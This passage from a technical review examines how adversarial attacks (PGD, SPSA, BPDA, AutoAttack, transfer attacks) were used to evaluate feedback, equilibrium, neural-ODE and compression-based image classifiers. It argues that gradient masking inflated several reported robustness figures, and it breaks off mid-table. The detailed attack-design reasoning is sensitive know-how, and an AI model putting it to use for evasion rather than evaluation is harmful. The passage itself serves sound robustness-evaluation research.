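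First-pass training images take little compute to generate, but they make the comparison between the two attacks uneven. The network was trained for 500 epochs on first-pass perturbations and never on end-to-end ones. Its first pass has learned to resist the first-pass attack, and its later rounds have learned to correct whatever effect that attack still has. All else being equal, the end-to-end attack should have succeeded more easily, since the training didn't cover its perturbations.

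An ordinary CNN has no such mismatch, because adversarial training attacks the only output it has. The first-pass attack therefore gives the fairest comparison between the CNN and CNN-F, since each network is tested against the attack used in its training. Separating the effect of training from the effect of the attack would require training a second CNN-F on end-to-end adversarial images and running both attacks on both versions of CNN-F. The published tables cover only networks trained on first-pass images.

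### The main results

The CIFAR-10 figures below are accuracies in per cent, at a budget of 8/255. The CNN-F figures are averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Ordinary CNN | CNN-F, last round | CNN-F, averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 79.09 | 78.68 ± 1.33 | 80.27 ± 0.69 |
| PGD, first pass | 42.31 | 48.90 ± 1.30 | 48.72 ± 0.64 |
| PGD, end to end | same | 49.35 ± 2.55 | 55.02 ± 1.91 |
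| SPSA, first pass | 66.61 | 68.75 ± 1.90 | 71.56 ± 2.03 |
| SPSA, end to end | same | 51.46 ± 3.22 | 58.83 ± 3.72 |
| Transfer | not applicable | 66.19 ± 1.37 | 67.09 ± 0.68 |

CNN-F beats the ordinary CNN by 6.6 points with last-round logits and 6.4 points with averaged logits when we compare the lowest figure in each column. The averaged version appears to gain 12.7 points under end-to-end PGD, but about half of that is because that attack is weak.

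With last-round logits, the two PGD attacks are too close to rank, because they differ by only 0.45 points and the end-to-end figure alone varies by 2.55 points between runs. With averaged logits, the gap is 6.3 points, much too large for run-to-run variation to explain easily. By the dominance argument, the end-to-end attack in this case failed to find adversarial versions of at least 6.3% of the images on average.

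Because the logits were averaged, the end-to-end attack should have done about as well as the first-pass attack if the gradients from the later rounds had vanished. It did clearly worse, so the later rounds probably contributed gradients that pointed the wrong way. This fits the problem with the gates better than the problem with depth.

The ranking of the two targets reverses under SPSA. With last-round logits, accuracy is 68.75% when SPSA attacks the first pass and 51.46% when it attacks the final output. This is roughly what one would expect from a network trained only on first-pass perturbations. It also suggests that the final output is a good target for an attacker who can get useful gradient estimates.

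The study's SPSA attack was weak. On the ordinary CNN, where backpropagation works well, it left accuracy 24 points higher than PGD did. Against the final output of CNN-F, it came within 2.1 points of PGD with last-round logits and within 3.8 points with averaged logits. Either SPSA suited this target unusually well, or end-to-end PGD was far weaker than it could have been. If SPSA's usual gap of 20 to 24 points behind PGD applied here, PGD with sound gradients would bring the last-round version down to about 30% accuracy, well below the reported minimum of 48.90%. This is an extrapolation from a few comparisons, not a measurement, but it is a reason to treat 48.90% as a loose upper bound.

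Evaluators often look for gradient masking by checking whether a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one. That check would not have revealed this problem, because SPSA never quite beats PGD on the same target. Comparing the gap between the two attacks on the ordinary CNN with the gap on the final output of CNN-F is more informative.

The ranking was different for adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, where the end-to-end attack was slightly stronger. With last-round logits, accuracy was 78.34% under end-to-end PGD and 79.19% under first-pass PGD. These networks were trained with one round instead of two, so the end-to-end gradient passed through fewer gates and layers, which is consistent with both reasons Huang and colleagues give. The difference is only 0.85 points, but an evaluator who ran only the first-pass attack because of the CIFAR-10 results would have reported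 too high a minimum accuracy.

### How the choice of attack reverses the rankings

Huang and colleagues also varied two design choices on CIFAR-10. One was how far back the feedback reaches. A lower block number means that the feedback stops closer to the image, so each round repeats more of the network. The other was the weight of the cross-entropy loss on clean images. These are the results with averaged logits:

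| Feedback stops at | Clean-loss weight | PGD, first pass | PGD, end to end | SPSA, end to end | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 0.05 | 45.61 | 67.44 | 70.15 | 64.85 |
| Block 4 | 0.05 | 47.03 | 63.59 | 65.63 | 65.92 |
| Block 5 | 0.05 | 48.72 | 55.02 | 58.83 | 67.09 |
| Block 5 | 0.1 | 46.77 | 63.43 | 66.25 | 65.56 |
| Block 5 | 0.5 | 44.60 | 68.76 | 68.80 | 67.53 |

Ranking the five models by accuracy under end-to-end PGD almost exactly reverses their ranking under first-pass PGD. The only exception is a pair of models that are within 0.3 points of each other on both measures. The model with a clean-loss weight of 0.5 has the highest accuracy of the five under the end-to-end attack, 68.76%, and the lowest under the first-pass attack, 44.60%. It beats the ordinary CNN's 42.31% by 26.5 points under the end-to-end attack and by 2.3 points under the first-pass attack. A developer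 who tuned the network on end-to-end accuracy would therefore pick the least robust of the five.

The results for feedback depth support the idea that gates in the loop degrade the gradient. The end-to-end attack falls further behind the first-pass attack, which ignores the loop, as each round repeats more of the network. It trails by 6.3 points with feedback to block 5, 16.6 points with feedback to block 4, and 21.8 points with feedback to block 3. With the last-round readout, the gaps are 0.5, 8.4 and 14.5 points.

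In the block 3 model, even perturbed images made on another network lower accuracy more than end-to-end PGD does, to 64.85% compared with 67.44%. End-to-end PGD should easily be the stronger attack, because the attacker has access to every weight of the model. The images from the other network are also more effective with a clean-loss weight of 0.5, although only by about one point.

The spread between training runs is also odd. For the model with a clean-loss weight of 0.1, the end-to-end figure varies by 7.77 points between runs, while the first-pass figure varies by only 1.38. The three networks are about equally vulnerable to the first-pass attack, so differences in true robustness are unlikely to explain the spread in the end-to-end results. The quality of the end-to-end gradient may instead vary from run to run.

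Huang and colleagues write that the models in the comparison of clean-loss weights trained with one round, but the figures for a weight of 0.05 exactly match those of the main CIFAR-10 model, which trained with two. The rows may therefore differ in the number of rounds as well as in the clean-loss weight, which makes the effect of the weight less certain. This doesn't affect the reversal, since each row compares two attacks on the same networks.

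The study's "Min" column gives the lowest accuracy over all attacks. For every CNN-F variant on CIFAR-10, it matches the first-pass PGD figure, including the standard deviation, so it is the average accuracy under the single strongest attack. The figure could be lower if an image counted as correct only when the network classified it correctly under every attack, because the end-to-end attack may have succeeded on some images where the first-pass attack failed.

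### The attacker who cannot see the intermediate outputs

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues remark that an attacker without access to intermediate outputs can mount only the end-to-end attack. They conclude that "one may prefer models with higher accuracy against end-to-end attack" and use this to justify a larger clean-loss weight.

In their main text, however, they attribute the end-to-end attack's weakness to obfuscated gradients and describe the first-pass attack as a way around them. If they are right, the high end-to-end figures in the appendix come at least partly from poor gradients and are a bad basis for choosing a model.

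An attacker who cannot see inside the network can't run end-to-end PGD either, so the relevant rows are end-to-end SPSA and transfer. Under SPSA, the ordinary CNN keeps 66.61% accuracy, while the main CNN-F models keep 51.46% with last-round logits and 58.83% with averaged logits, about 15 and 8 points lower.

The version with a clean-loss weight of 0.5 does better, at 68.80% with averaged logits, about 2 points above the ordinary CNN. The appendix's conclusion that the larger weight is better than the smaller one therefore holds for an attacker limited to SPSA queries, but the larger weight improves only slightly on having no feedback. SPSA did much worse than PGD on the ordinary CNN, so a better query attack could change all of these figures.

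### Attacks missing from the comparison

The adversarial comparison on CIFAR-10 used only PGD, SPSA and transfer attacks, and PGD ran for just seven steps. More steps might have strengthened both the first-pass and end-to-end attacks. They would matter most for the end-to-end attack, because its unreliable gradients leave more errors for later steps to correct.

One conference reviewer of Huang and colleagues' paper asked whether someone could design an attack specific to CNN-F. Two others wanted comparisons with other networks built for robustness. The published comparison still has an ordinary CNN as its only baseline and includes no attack that combines the first pass with the later rounds.

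Such an attack would be easy to write down. One option is to add up the losses of all the rounds:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} L\big(z_t(x+\delta), y\big)$$

The term for $t = 0$ has a clean gradient that passes through no feedback gates, and the other terms attack the later rounds as far as their gradients allow. Separate losses give each round its own class weights, whereas cross-entropy on the averaged logits gives every round the same ones, so one round's outputs can weaken the attack on another. The attacker could also scale down the later terms if their gradients were misleading.

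Another option is to start end-to-end PGD from the first-pass attack's output image and keep the most damaging image found along the way. If damage is judged by whether the complete model misclassifies the image, this attack can't do worse than the first-pass attack. It would have removed the 6.3-point anomaly, and any further drop in accuracy would have shown what the end-to-end gradient adds.

The study also didn't include AutoAttack, which appeared in the same year. Two of its components, Square and the margin-based version of APGD, would have been informative even on their own.

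### Later feedback and predictive-coding networks

Later designs in the same family used quite different attacks, so their robustness figures are hard to compare with those of CNN-F. *Predify* (Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues, 2021) added predictive-coding feedback to two pretrained ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. At each timestep, a layer's new activity combines the input from the layer below, the prediction from the layer above and its own previous value, with default weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The network also takes a small step to reduce the error in reconstructing the layer below. At timestep 0, the network gives the same answers as the original classifier.

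The feedback does help with random noise. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the accuracy of the EfficientNetB0 version rose from 17.03% to 23.59% over 15 timesteps, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points. This test involves no attacker, so weak gradients cannot have produced the gain.

The adversarial results are harder to interpret. Choksi and colleagues took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly at every timestep and ran targeted attacks, which try to force a particular wrong class. They compared the attacks' success rate at each timestep with the rate at timestep 0. On average, the attacks succeeded less often at later timesteps, though this trend reversed at some attack budgets. The networks had no adversarial training, and the researchers acknowledge that these networks are far less robust than those with the best defences.

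This experiment compares an attack on the original classifier with attacks on a deeper, recurrent version of it. If gradients get worse with each timestep, success rates will fall even if the network gains no robustness. An exact end-to-end attack also needs second derivatives, because the update step contains a gradient, and Choksi and colleagues do not say how their attacks handled this. They also ran HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only predicted labels, on 100 images and one of the two networks, and it became less successful on average too. The reported results don't include a first-pass attack, which would have required only testing the timestep-0 adversarial images on the later timesteps. This kind of attack did the most damage to CNN-F on CIFAR-10.

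In *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops*, Rafid and Sandu (2023) introduce FLAT, which passes the classifier's output to a small controller network that predicts a correction to the image. The model subtracts the correction and classifies the image again. Unlike CNN-F's training attack, FLAT's targets the final output, using ten-step PGD through the whole unrolled model. The test attack also targets the final output.

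On CIFAR-10 with a large Wide ResNet, FLAT reached 73.10% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 49.01% for standard adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher (93.61% against 87.32%). On CIFAR-100, FLAT had no advantage (45.52% against 45.74%). Rafid and Sandu also found that sending the image through the controller several times added little.

Moving from 20 to 100 PGD steps changed the CIFAR-10 figure by only 0.33 points, so the attack wasn't short of steps, but more steps don't help when the gradient points the wrong way. The other attacks in the evaluation also use gradients. They were a single-step gradient attack, PGD with momentum, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which looks for a small change that causes an error. The evaluation had no gradient-free attack and no separate first-pass attack, which would take the gradient from the classifier's output before the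 correction. FLAT's controller is an ordinary network without sign-dependent gates, so its end-to-end gradient may well be better than CNN-F's. But a 24-point gain on one dataset and none on another should be checked with an attack that fails in a different way from PGD, and the first-pass attack would have taken less compute than the attacks already run.

*Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024) has the most limited attacker. Ganjidoost and Orchard placed a predictive-coding network in front of an ordinary classifier. This network adjusts the image until its internal energy, a measure of its prediction errors, settles at a lower level, and the classifier then receives the adjusted image. They generated all the adversarial images by attacking the classifier alone, without accounting for the predictive-coding network's adjustments.

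The protection depended heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10 images that the predictive-coding network had classified correctly before the attack, C&W fooled the convolutional classifier 99.96% of the time, and the adjustment cut that to 17.48%. For three methods that follow the sign of the gradient, including PGD, the average error rate fell only from 76.13% to 53.23%. Ganjidoost and Orchard call the defence ineffective against those three and leave the reason for future work. One plausible reason is that C&W changes images as little as it can, so they tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment can bring them back, whereas PGD keeps moving the image after the classifier has made a mistake. An attacker who included the adjustment in the search could move the image even further.

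None of these three papers reports a new test of CNN-F. Choksi and colleagues cite its published robustness gains, and Rafid and Sandu compare FLAT with six other adversarial training methods, none of which uses feedback.

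## Experiments on models that solve for a fixed point

CNN-F runs a set number of rounds, whereas a deep equilibrium model uses a solver to find a state that another round wouldn't change. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient from the final state alone, without unrolling the solver's steps. This works if the solver has converged, but the gradient can be badly wrong if the solver stopped early.

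### The gradient at the end state

The end state satisfies $s^* = F(s^*, x)$. Let $A$ be the Jacobian of $F$ with respect to the state and $B$ its Jacobian with respect to the image, both at $s^*$. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

$$\frac{ds^*}{dx} = A\,\frac{ds^*}{dx} + B \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{ds^*}{dx} = (I - A)^{-1}B$$

This is implicit differentiation. The gradient that PGD needs is then

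$$\nabla_x L = B^{\top}u^*, \qquad u^* = A^{\top}u^* + \nabla_{s^*} L$$

The equation for $u^*$ is another fixed-point problem, so the software runs a second solver to solve it. The formula does not include the path that the first solver took. If the spectral radius of $A$ (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1, then $(I-A)^{-1} = I + A + A^2 + \cdots$, and the implicit gradient equals the gradient from unrolling infinitely many rounds.

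The derivation assumes that the equation holds at $x$ and at nearby images. If the solver stops early, the model answers from some other state, and the formula describes a state that the model never reached. A one-number model shows how much this can matter. Let $F(s,x) = as + x$, start from $s_0 = 0$ and simply repeat the layer $T$ times:

$$\frac{ds_T}{dx} = \frac{1-a^T}{1-a}, \qquad \text{implicit gradient} = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

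With $a = 0.5$ and eight rounds, the true slope is 1.99 and the implicit gradient is 2. With $a = -1.5$, the state swings more widely each round, and after eight rounds the true slope is −9.85 while the implicit gradient is 0.4. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so following the implicit gradient would push $x$ the wrong way at every step.

### A model that never settled

Yang and colleagues ran into a failure of this kind on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They adversarially trained an equilibrium model with about as many weights as ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and used the implicit gradient (which they call "exact") throughout. They limited the forward solver to 8 steps and the backward solver to 7. To check for convergence, they measured the gap between $F(s,x)$ and $s$ as a fraction of the size of $F(s,x)$. It stayed above 0.75 at every step.

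They also attacked this model with an approximate, unrolled gradient. It starts from the solver's last state, applies the layer $k$ more times with damping, and differentiates through those extra applications only:

$$\hat s_j = (1-\lambda)\,\hat s_{j-1} + \lambda F(\hat s_{j-1}, x), \qquad j = 1, \dots, k$$

The model had 78.24% accuracy on clean images. PGD with the exact gradient raised accuracy slightly, to 79.97% after ten steps and 80.10% after a thousand. With the unrolled gradient, ten steps of PGD lowered accuracy to 37.07%. The gradient-free Square attack lowered accuracy to 5.95%.

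Adversarial training probably helped to cause this. It rewards any weights that make the training attack fail, including weights that make the attack's gradient less useful. Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by increasing the penalty on the layer's Jacobian to as much as eight times its usual weight, but the solver still failed to converge. In the run with the heaviest penalty, the spectral radius rose far above 1 during training while accuracy under the exact-gradient attack stayed above 60%. They also kept the checkpoint that scored best under ten-step PGD with the training gradient, which favours checkpoints on which that attack is broken.

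Two other changes did restore convergence: allowing 18 forward and 20 backward steps, and training with the unrolled gradient. Training with the unrolled gradient was also faster and reduced the relative gap to 0.04 within the original 8 steps. PGD was then stronger than Square on both models, as it usually is on ordinary networks. On the model with more solver steps, accuracy was 39.92% under PGD and 47.20% under Square. On the model trained with unrolling, it was 42.67% under PGD and 45.34% under Square.

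### Attacks on the states along the way

Convergence fixes the gradient of the final state, but an equilibrium model can compute its output from any state the solver passes through, since all of them have the same shape. Yang and colleagues tested an early-exit output, which classifies a state from partway through the solve, and an ensemble output, which classifies the average of all the states. Under standard PGD, the early states looked much more robust than the final one because the gradient did not account for them.

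To attack those states directly, Yang and colleagues estimated gradients for them in two ways. The first, simultaneous adjoint, updates an estimate of $u^*$ alongside the forward solve. Broyden's method, the solver they used, already maintains a matrix $M_n$ that approximates the inverse Jacobian of $F(s,x) - s$. The attack reuses it:

$$u_{n+1} = u_n - \beta M_n\big(A_n^{\top}u_n + \nabla_{s_n} L - u_n\big)$$

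Here $A_n$ is the layer's Jacobian at the current state $s_n$, and $\beta$ is a step size. The bracketed term measures how far $u_n$ is from solving the backward equation at that state. The second method, unrolled intermediates, starts the damped iteration above at $s_n$ instead of at the last state.

The table gives accuracies in per cent under ten-step PGD for the model trained with unrolling. "Averaged" means the attack averages gradients from many states.

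| Gradient used by the attack | Final-state output | Early-exit output | Ensemble output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 78.03 | 79.57 | 79.67 |
| Adjoint, final state | 49.81 | 54.90 | 51.52 |
| Adjoint, intermediate state | 59.49 | 39.19 | 52.43 |
| Adjoint, averaged | 54.91 | 42.76 | 49.47 |
| Unrolled, final state | 42.67 | 51.90 | 49.02 |
| Unrolled, intermediate state | 62.24 | 29.38 | 55.10 |
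| Unrolled, averaged | 51.52 | 34.20 | 47.12 |

The most effective state to attack depends on which state the classifier uses for its prediction. With unrolled gradients, attacking the final state reduces the final output's accuracy to 42.67%, while attacking an intermediate state reduces it only to 62.24%. For the early-exit output, the intermediate-state attack is stronger, reducing accuracy to 29.38%, compared with 51.90% for the final-state attack. The ensemble output is most vulnerable to attacks that use averaged gradients.

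The 62.24% figure needs some care because Yang and colleagues chose the intermediate attack that did the most damage to the early exit, then used it against all three outputs. A different intermediate attack might have been more effective against the final state.

The attack that produced the 29.38% result is close to a first-pass attack. It starts from the first state and differentiates through one more application of the layer, yet it does the most damage to the third state, from which the early exit takes its output. Unrolling from the third state gives a weak attack on that state. The gradient therefore doesn't have to come from the state that gives the answer, so an evaluator has to search over starting points.

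The difference was largest for a model trained with the exact gradient and 50 solver steps in each direction. Its early exit kept 73.93% accuracy under the unrolled final-state attack and 12.44% under the adjoint attack on an intermediate state. Yang and colleagues had chosen the exit point by looking for the state with the highest accuracy under standard PGD, which also tends to select the state where standard PGD is least effective as an attack.

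### Choosing the figure to compare

Yang and colleagues take the lowest accuracy for each output and then the highest of those minimums, because the developer picks an output first and the attacker then picks the best attack on it. In the table above, the minimums are 42.67%, 29.38% and 47.12%, so the model scores 47.12% with the ensemble output. AutoAttack lowers the first two minimums to 37.27% and 25.41% but leaves the third unchanged.

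Each minimum is only an upper bound, so taking the maximum can select an output just because nobody has found a good attack on it. This is plausible for the ensemble output. The model classifies the average state, but the averaged attack combines the gradients of separate losses, one per state. A true end-to-end attack would differentiate through the eight solver steps to that average, and the study does not include one. Differentiating through eight steps should not take too much memory, and Yang and colleagues note that a white-box attacker need not keep to the model's memory limit.

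They then compare their best outputs with ordinary networks of similar size, all adversarially trained:

| Model | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 48.51 |
| Equilibrium model, large | 79.67 | 47.12 | 48.37 | 47.12 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 | 52.19 |
| Equilibrium model, extra large | 81.17 | 51.70 | 54.09 | 51.70 |

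Yang and colleagues describe the equilibrium models as competitive or even slightly more robust. The extra-large model is ahead only under AutoAttack. Judged by each model's lowest figure, the equilibrium models trail by 1.4 and 0.5 points, and they are less accurate on clean images. The study reports no error bars, so gaps this small don't establish a ranking.

AutoAttack is much stronger than ten steps of PGD on the ordinary networks, as expected, but weaker on the equilibrium models. Yang and colleagues suggest that it overfits to gradients that are approximate or that belong to a different state from the one giving the answer. If so, the equilibrium models' figures are looser upper bounds than the ordinary networks', and the true gaps may be wider.

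In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), the same three researchers and a fourth, acknowledge that the earlier models did worse than ordinary networks. They searched more thoroughly this time, with 144 attacks that covered every starting state, nine unrolling lengths and two damping values. The strongest attacks on their best model started from the middle of the solve, between the third and fifth states. After this search, AutoAttack was usually stronger than PGD again, which supports the view that AutoAttack's earlier weakness came from badly chosen gradients.

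They also proposed two defences. One adjusts the image during the solve to make the model's intermediate predictions more confident. The other trains on the loss at randomly chosen solver states. These are the accuracies with ordinary PGD-based adversarial training:

| Model | PGD at the final state | Best intermediate PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50.55 | 49.45 | 47.58 |
| With image adjustment | 53.01 | 51.62 | 49.31 |
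| With random-state loss | 51.05 | 48.18 | 48.09 |
| With both | 54.91 | 49.22 | 43.79 |

Of the four models, the one with both defences ranks first under PGD at the final state and last under AutoAttack. An evaluator who ran only PGD at the final state would have chosen the worst model, much as one who relied on end-to-end PGD would have chosen the least robust CNN-F.

The combination did better with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. It reached 51.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 49.14% for a ResNet-18 trained the same way. Part of that lead may come from the image adjustment, which the attacks did not differentiate through. The full model's accuracy was 55.19% on perturbed images made using the model without the adjustment, and 55.18% on those made using the full model. Including the adjustment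 in the attacked model therefore barely helped the attacker, but a gradient that accounted for it might have helped more.

Certified defences avoid the question of which gradient to use because they prove that no perturbation within some radius changes the classifier's answer. They therefore give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) applies randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier's averaged behaviour under random noise. Its guarantee limits the total (Euclidean) size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel, so it can't be compared directly with the accuracies at 8/255.

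### Neural ODEs and solvers that choose their own steps

A neural ODE also hands its forward computation to a solver. A small network specifies how fast the state changes, and the solver follows the state from time 0 to a fixed end time. Some solvers use steps of constant length. An adaptive solver makes two estimates of each step, compares them, and repeats the step with a shorter length if they differ too much. For Dopri5, a common adaptive solver, the basic rule is

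$$h_{\text{new}} = h \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{\text{err}}\Big)^{1/5}$$

where $h$ is the step length and err is the difference between the estimates relative to a chosen tolerance. The solver accepts the step if err is at most 1. The path therefore depends on the image, and the accept-or-reject test acts as an abrupt gate.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a provably stable neural ODE and then found that it was much less robust than it first appeared. They replaced the first layer of a ten-layer ResNet with the stable block and trained the network only on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), it kept 62.35% accuracy, compared with 45.24% for an ordinary ResNet trained with TRADES. Its accuracy was 11.68% under SPSA and 0% under the C&W attack, compared with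 65.97% and 39.77% for the TRADES network.

The stability proof correctly shows that for any permitted change in the block's output, there is some radius within which changes to its input are safe, however long the ODE runs. But that radius may be smaller than the attacker's budget.

To find the cause, Huang, Yu and colleagues trained versions of a larger network with different solvers. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers. With Dopri5, an adaptive-step solver, it was 71.20% at a tolerance of 0.1 and 63.87% at a tolerance of 0.001. An ordinary neural ODE without the stable design showed the same difference between solver types. Dopri5's step lengths also changed during the attack. At the looser tolerance, the first step of one ODE covered 0.262 of the time interval after one PGD iteration and 0.244 after a thousand.

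The solver comparison is confounded because each solver had its own trained network, and the networks may differ in more than their gradients. A cleaner test would apply BPDA to the solver by taking a network trained with Dopri5, computing gradients through a fixed-step solver, and testing the resulting images on the original Dopri5 network. The SPSA and C&W results avoid this confound because those attacks were run on the same networks as PGD, and they are strong evidence of gradient masking.

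Later work divides on the explanation. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) accepts that the robustness appears only with adaptive solvers and may come partly or wholly from masking. *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation* (2022) disagrees and credits the time horizon, meaning how long the ODE runs, because longer horizons gave more robustness. However, a longer horizon can also give an adaptive solver more steps and more accept-or-reject decisions, so masking could produce the same trend under PGD. The horizon also doesn't explain why accuracy fell to zero under C&W. (SODEF, another neural ODE defence, is among those that Croce and colleagues later re-tested.)

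### Newer models that settle or loop

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested networks in which neighbouring layers feed back to each other until the whole state settles. They took the PGD gradient from the output at different time steps. The output layer doesn't update until the fourth step, so a gradient from an earlier step would contain no information. The attack grew stronger as the network ran longer and levelled off at about 70 steps. If settling had destroyed the gradient, the later attacks should have been weaker, so this is good evidence against that kind of masking. AutoAttack gave results similar to PGD's.

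Their headline comparison is less useful because it averages accuracy over four kinds of attack and every attack strength. On CIFAR-10, the settling network averages 58% and adversarially trained CNNs average 60% to 61%. Weak attacks and small budgets raise these averages, so the gap between the two kinds of network could be much larger in the worst case.

Extra rounds can also add very little robustness. Against a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, the image-and-text loop of Liu and colleagues had 45.98% accuracy on the texture dataset with one round and 46.69% with three. The time per image nearly tripled, so they used one round in their main experiments.

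Networks of coupled oscillators have produced striking recent results. In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), each unit is a rotating vector that its neighbours repeatedly pull towards agreement. These networks resisted AutoAttack with EOT without adversarial training. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), Habibi, Ziu and colleagues trained such a network first to predict one altered view of an image from another, then to classify images. The network runs three blocks of three update steps each, starting from random states. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it kept 76.63% accuracy under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, with gradients averaged over 20 random draws. The oscillator network without the predictive training kept 64.98%, and an ordinary ResNet with that training kept almost no accuracy.

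To check for gradient masking, Habibi and colleagues also used the Square attack, PGD with up to 100 steps and five restarts, and images perturbed using a ResNet-50. EOT accounts for the random starting states, but it can't correct a gradient that the update steps distort, and none of the listed attacks targets an earlier update step.

That gap matters more because Habibi and colleagues found that the robustness appears when each oscillator has two dimensions and drops sharply when it has four, although clean accuracy rises. They conclude that robustness depends on a narrow range of dynamics. Another possible explanation is that the two-dimensional version has worse gradients, as the adaptive neural ODEs did. Testing the two-dimensional network on perturbed images made on the four-dimensional one would help to separate these explanations, since the two networks are much more alike than either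 is to a ResNet-50.

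## Experiments on compression defences, where each attack sometimes wins

A compression defence applies lossy compression to the incoming image, reconstructs it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The compression discards fine detail and is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation with it. Because the compressor is a separate part, researchers can swap it without changing the classifier or the attacks, which is hard to do with a feedback network or an equilibrium model. They can also run the image through the compressor many times, which makes the defence an iterated model.

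Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, found that JPEG compression often undid small perturbations made with a single gradient step but failed on larger ones. They concluded that JPEG could not protect a classifier by itself. In 2017, Shin and Song got past the defence by attacking through a differentiable approximation of JPEG.

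### The same attacks on different compressors

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put various compressors in front of standard ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers had no adversarial training, so any robustness must come almost entirely from the compressor.

The attack on the bare classifier is a transfer attack from the static model and corresponds to a first-pass attack. Räber and colleagues call it "black-box", although it uses the classifier's gradients. The end-to-end attack also differentiates through the compressor. Two other attacks use BPDA, one with the identity function as the substitute for the compressor and the other with a neural network trained to imitate it.

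The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255. HiFiC and the high-realism version of CRDR are designed to produce natural-looking images, and they fill in plausible texture where compression has removed the original. The other compressors put more weight on staying close to the original pixels.

| Compressor | No attack | Bare classifier | End to end | BPDA, identity | BPDA, learned stand-in |
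|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 48.76 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 65.68 | 8.72 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 58.79 | 16.43 | 40.00 | 17.98 |
| HiFiC | 61.53 | 59.52 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 16.30 | 39.36 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

With Hyperprior, the attack on the bare classifier lowers accuracy by 30 points, while the end-to-end attack has no effect. With HiFiC, the end-to-end attack is the stronger one, lowering accuracy by almost 50 points compared with only 2 for the attack on the bare classifier. An evaluator who chose an attack based on results from one compressor would therefore have chosen the weaker attack for the other.

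Running both attacks and keeping the lower accuracy is better, but it still overstates Hyperprior's robustness by nearly 48 points. The lower accuracy is 48.76%, while the learned stand-in brings it down to 0.98%. The end-to-end attack left accuracy at 78.84%, and by the dominance argument, the gap between that and 48.76% already proves that it failed as an optimiser.

### How the learned stand-in works

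The stand-in is a U-Net, an image-to-image network that shrinks its input and then expands it. Räber and colleagues trained one per compressor for 20 epochs to minimise the absolute pixel difference between its output and the compressor's real reconstruction. They used each batch of images four times, once clean and three times with added noise, so that the U-Net also learned how the compressor treats perturbed images.

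Write $g$ for the compressor, $g'$ for the U-Net and $f$ for the classifier. The attack then uses

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx J_{g'}(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L(f(u), y)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

where $J_{g'}$ is the Jacobian of the U-Net. Replacing it with the identity matrix gives the simpler version of BPDA. Both substitutes do well against Hyperprior, probably because Hyperprior changes the image so little. The undefended ResNet-50 has 80.64% clean accuracy and loses only about 2 points when Hyperprior is added. HiFiC and CRDR rebuild the image more freely, and on them both substitutes are worse than the true gradient.

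The comparison in the table isn't quite even, because the stand-in attack ran for 100 steps and the end-to-end attack for 10. Running the end-to-end attack for 400 steps cut JPEG's accuracy to 0.26%, which makes it stronger than the stand-in attack and reverses the table's ranking. The ranking for Hyperprior doesn't change, since 400 end-to-end steps still left accuracy at 78.92%.

The step counts also weaken one of the paper's explanations. At 16/255, the stand-in reduced high-realism CRDR's accuracy to 7.98%, while the end-to-end attack, using ten steps, reduced it to 13.93%. Räber and colleagues suggest that such large perturbations push images outside the normal range and make the true gradient less useful. The simpler explanation is that ten steps were too few, since the end-to-end attack reduced accuracy to 2.54% when it had 100 steps, the same number as the stand-in.

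Another attack left out the classifier and aimed only to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible. It barely worked, leaving accuracy at 68.67% with JPEG and 55.67% with high-realism CRDR. Tramèr and colleagues' advice to look for one weak component didn't help here, perhaps because a badly reconstructed image can still be easy to classify.

A more successful attack ran the deployed version of CRDR forwards but differentiated through a version with a different β, the setting that controls realism. For high-realism CRDR at 8/255, differentiating through the deployed β of 5.12 left 24.32% accuracy, and using 0.64 instead left 21.18%. Using 0 was worse for the attacker, leaving 28.82%.

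### The random-gradient control

To find out whether Hyperprior's gradient carried any information, Räber and colleagues replaced it with a random vector and ran the attack again. The random version shows what PGD achieves when it has no idea which way to go. These are the accuracies after 400 steps on 5,000 images, where clean accuracy was 79.20%:

| Budget | Real gradient | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
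| 2/255 | 79.06 | 79.10 |
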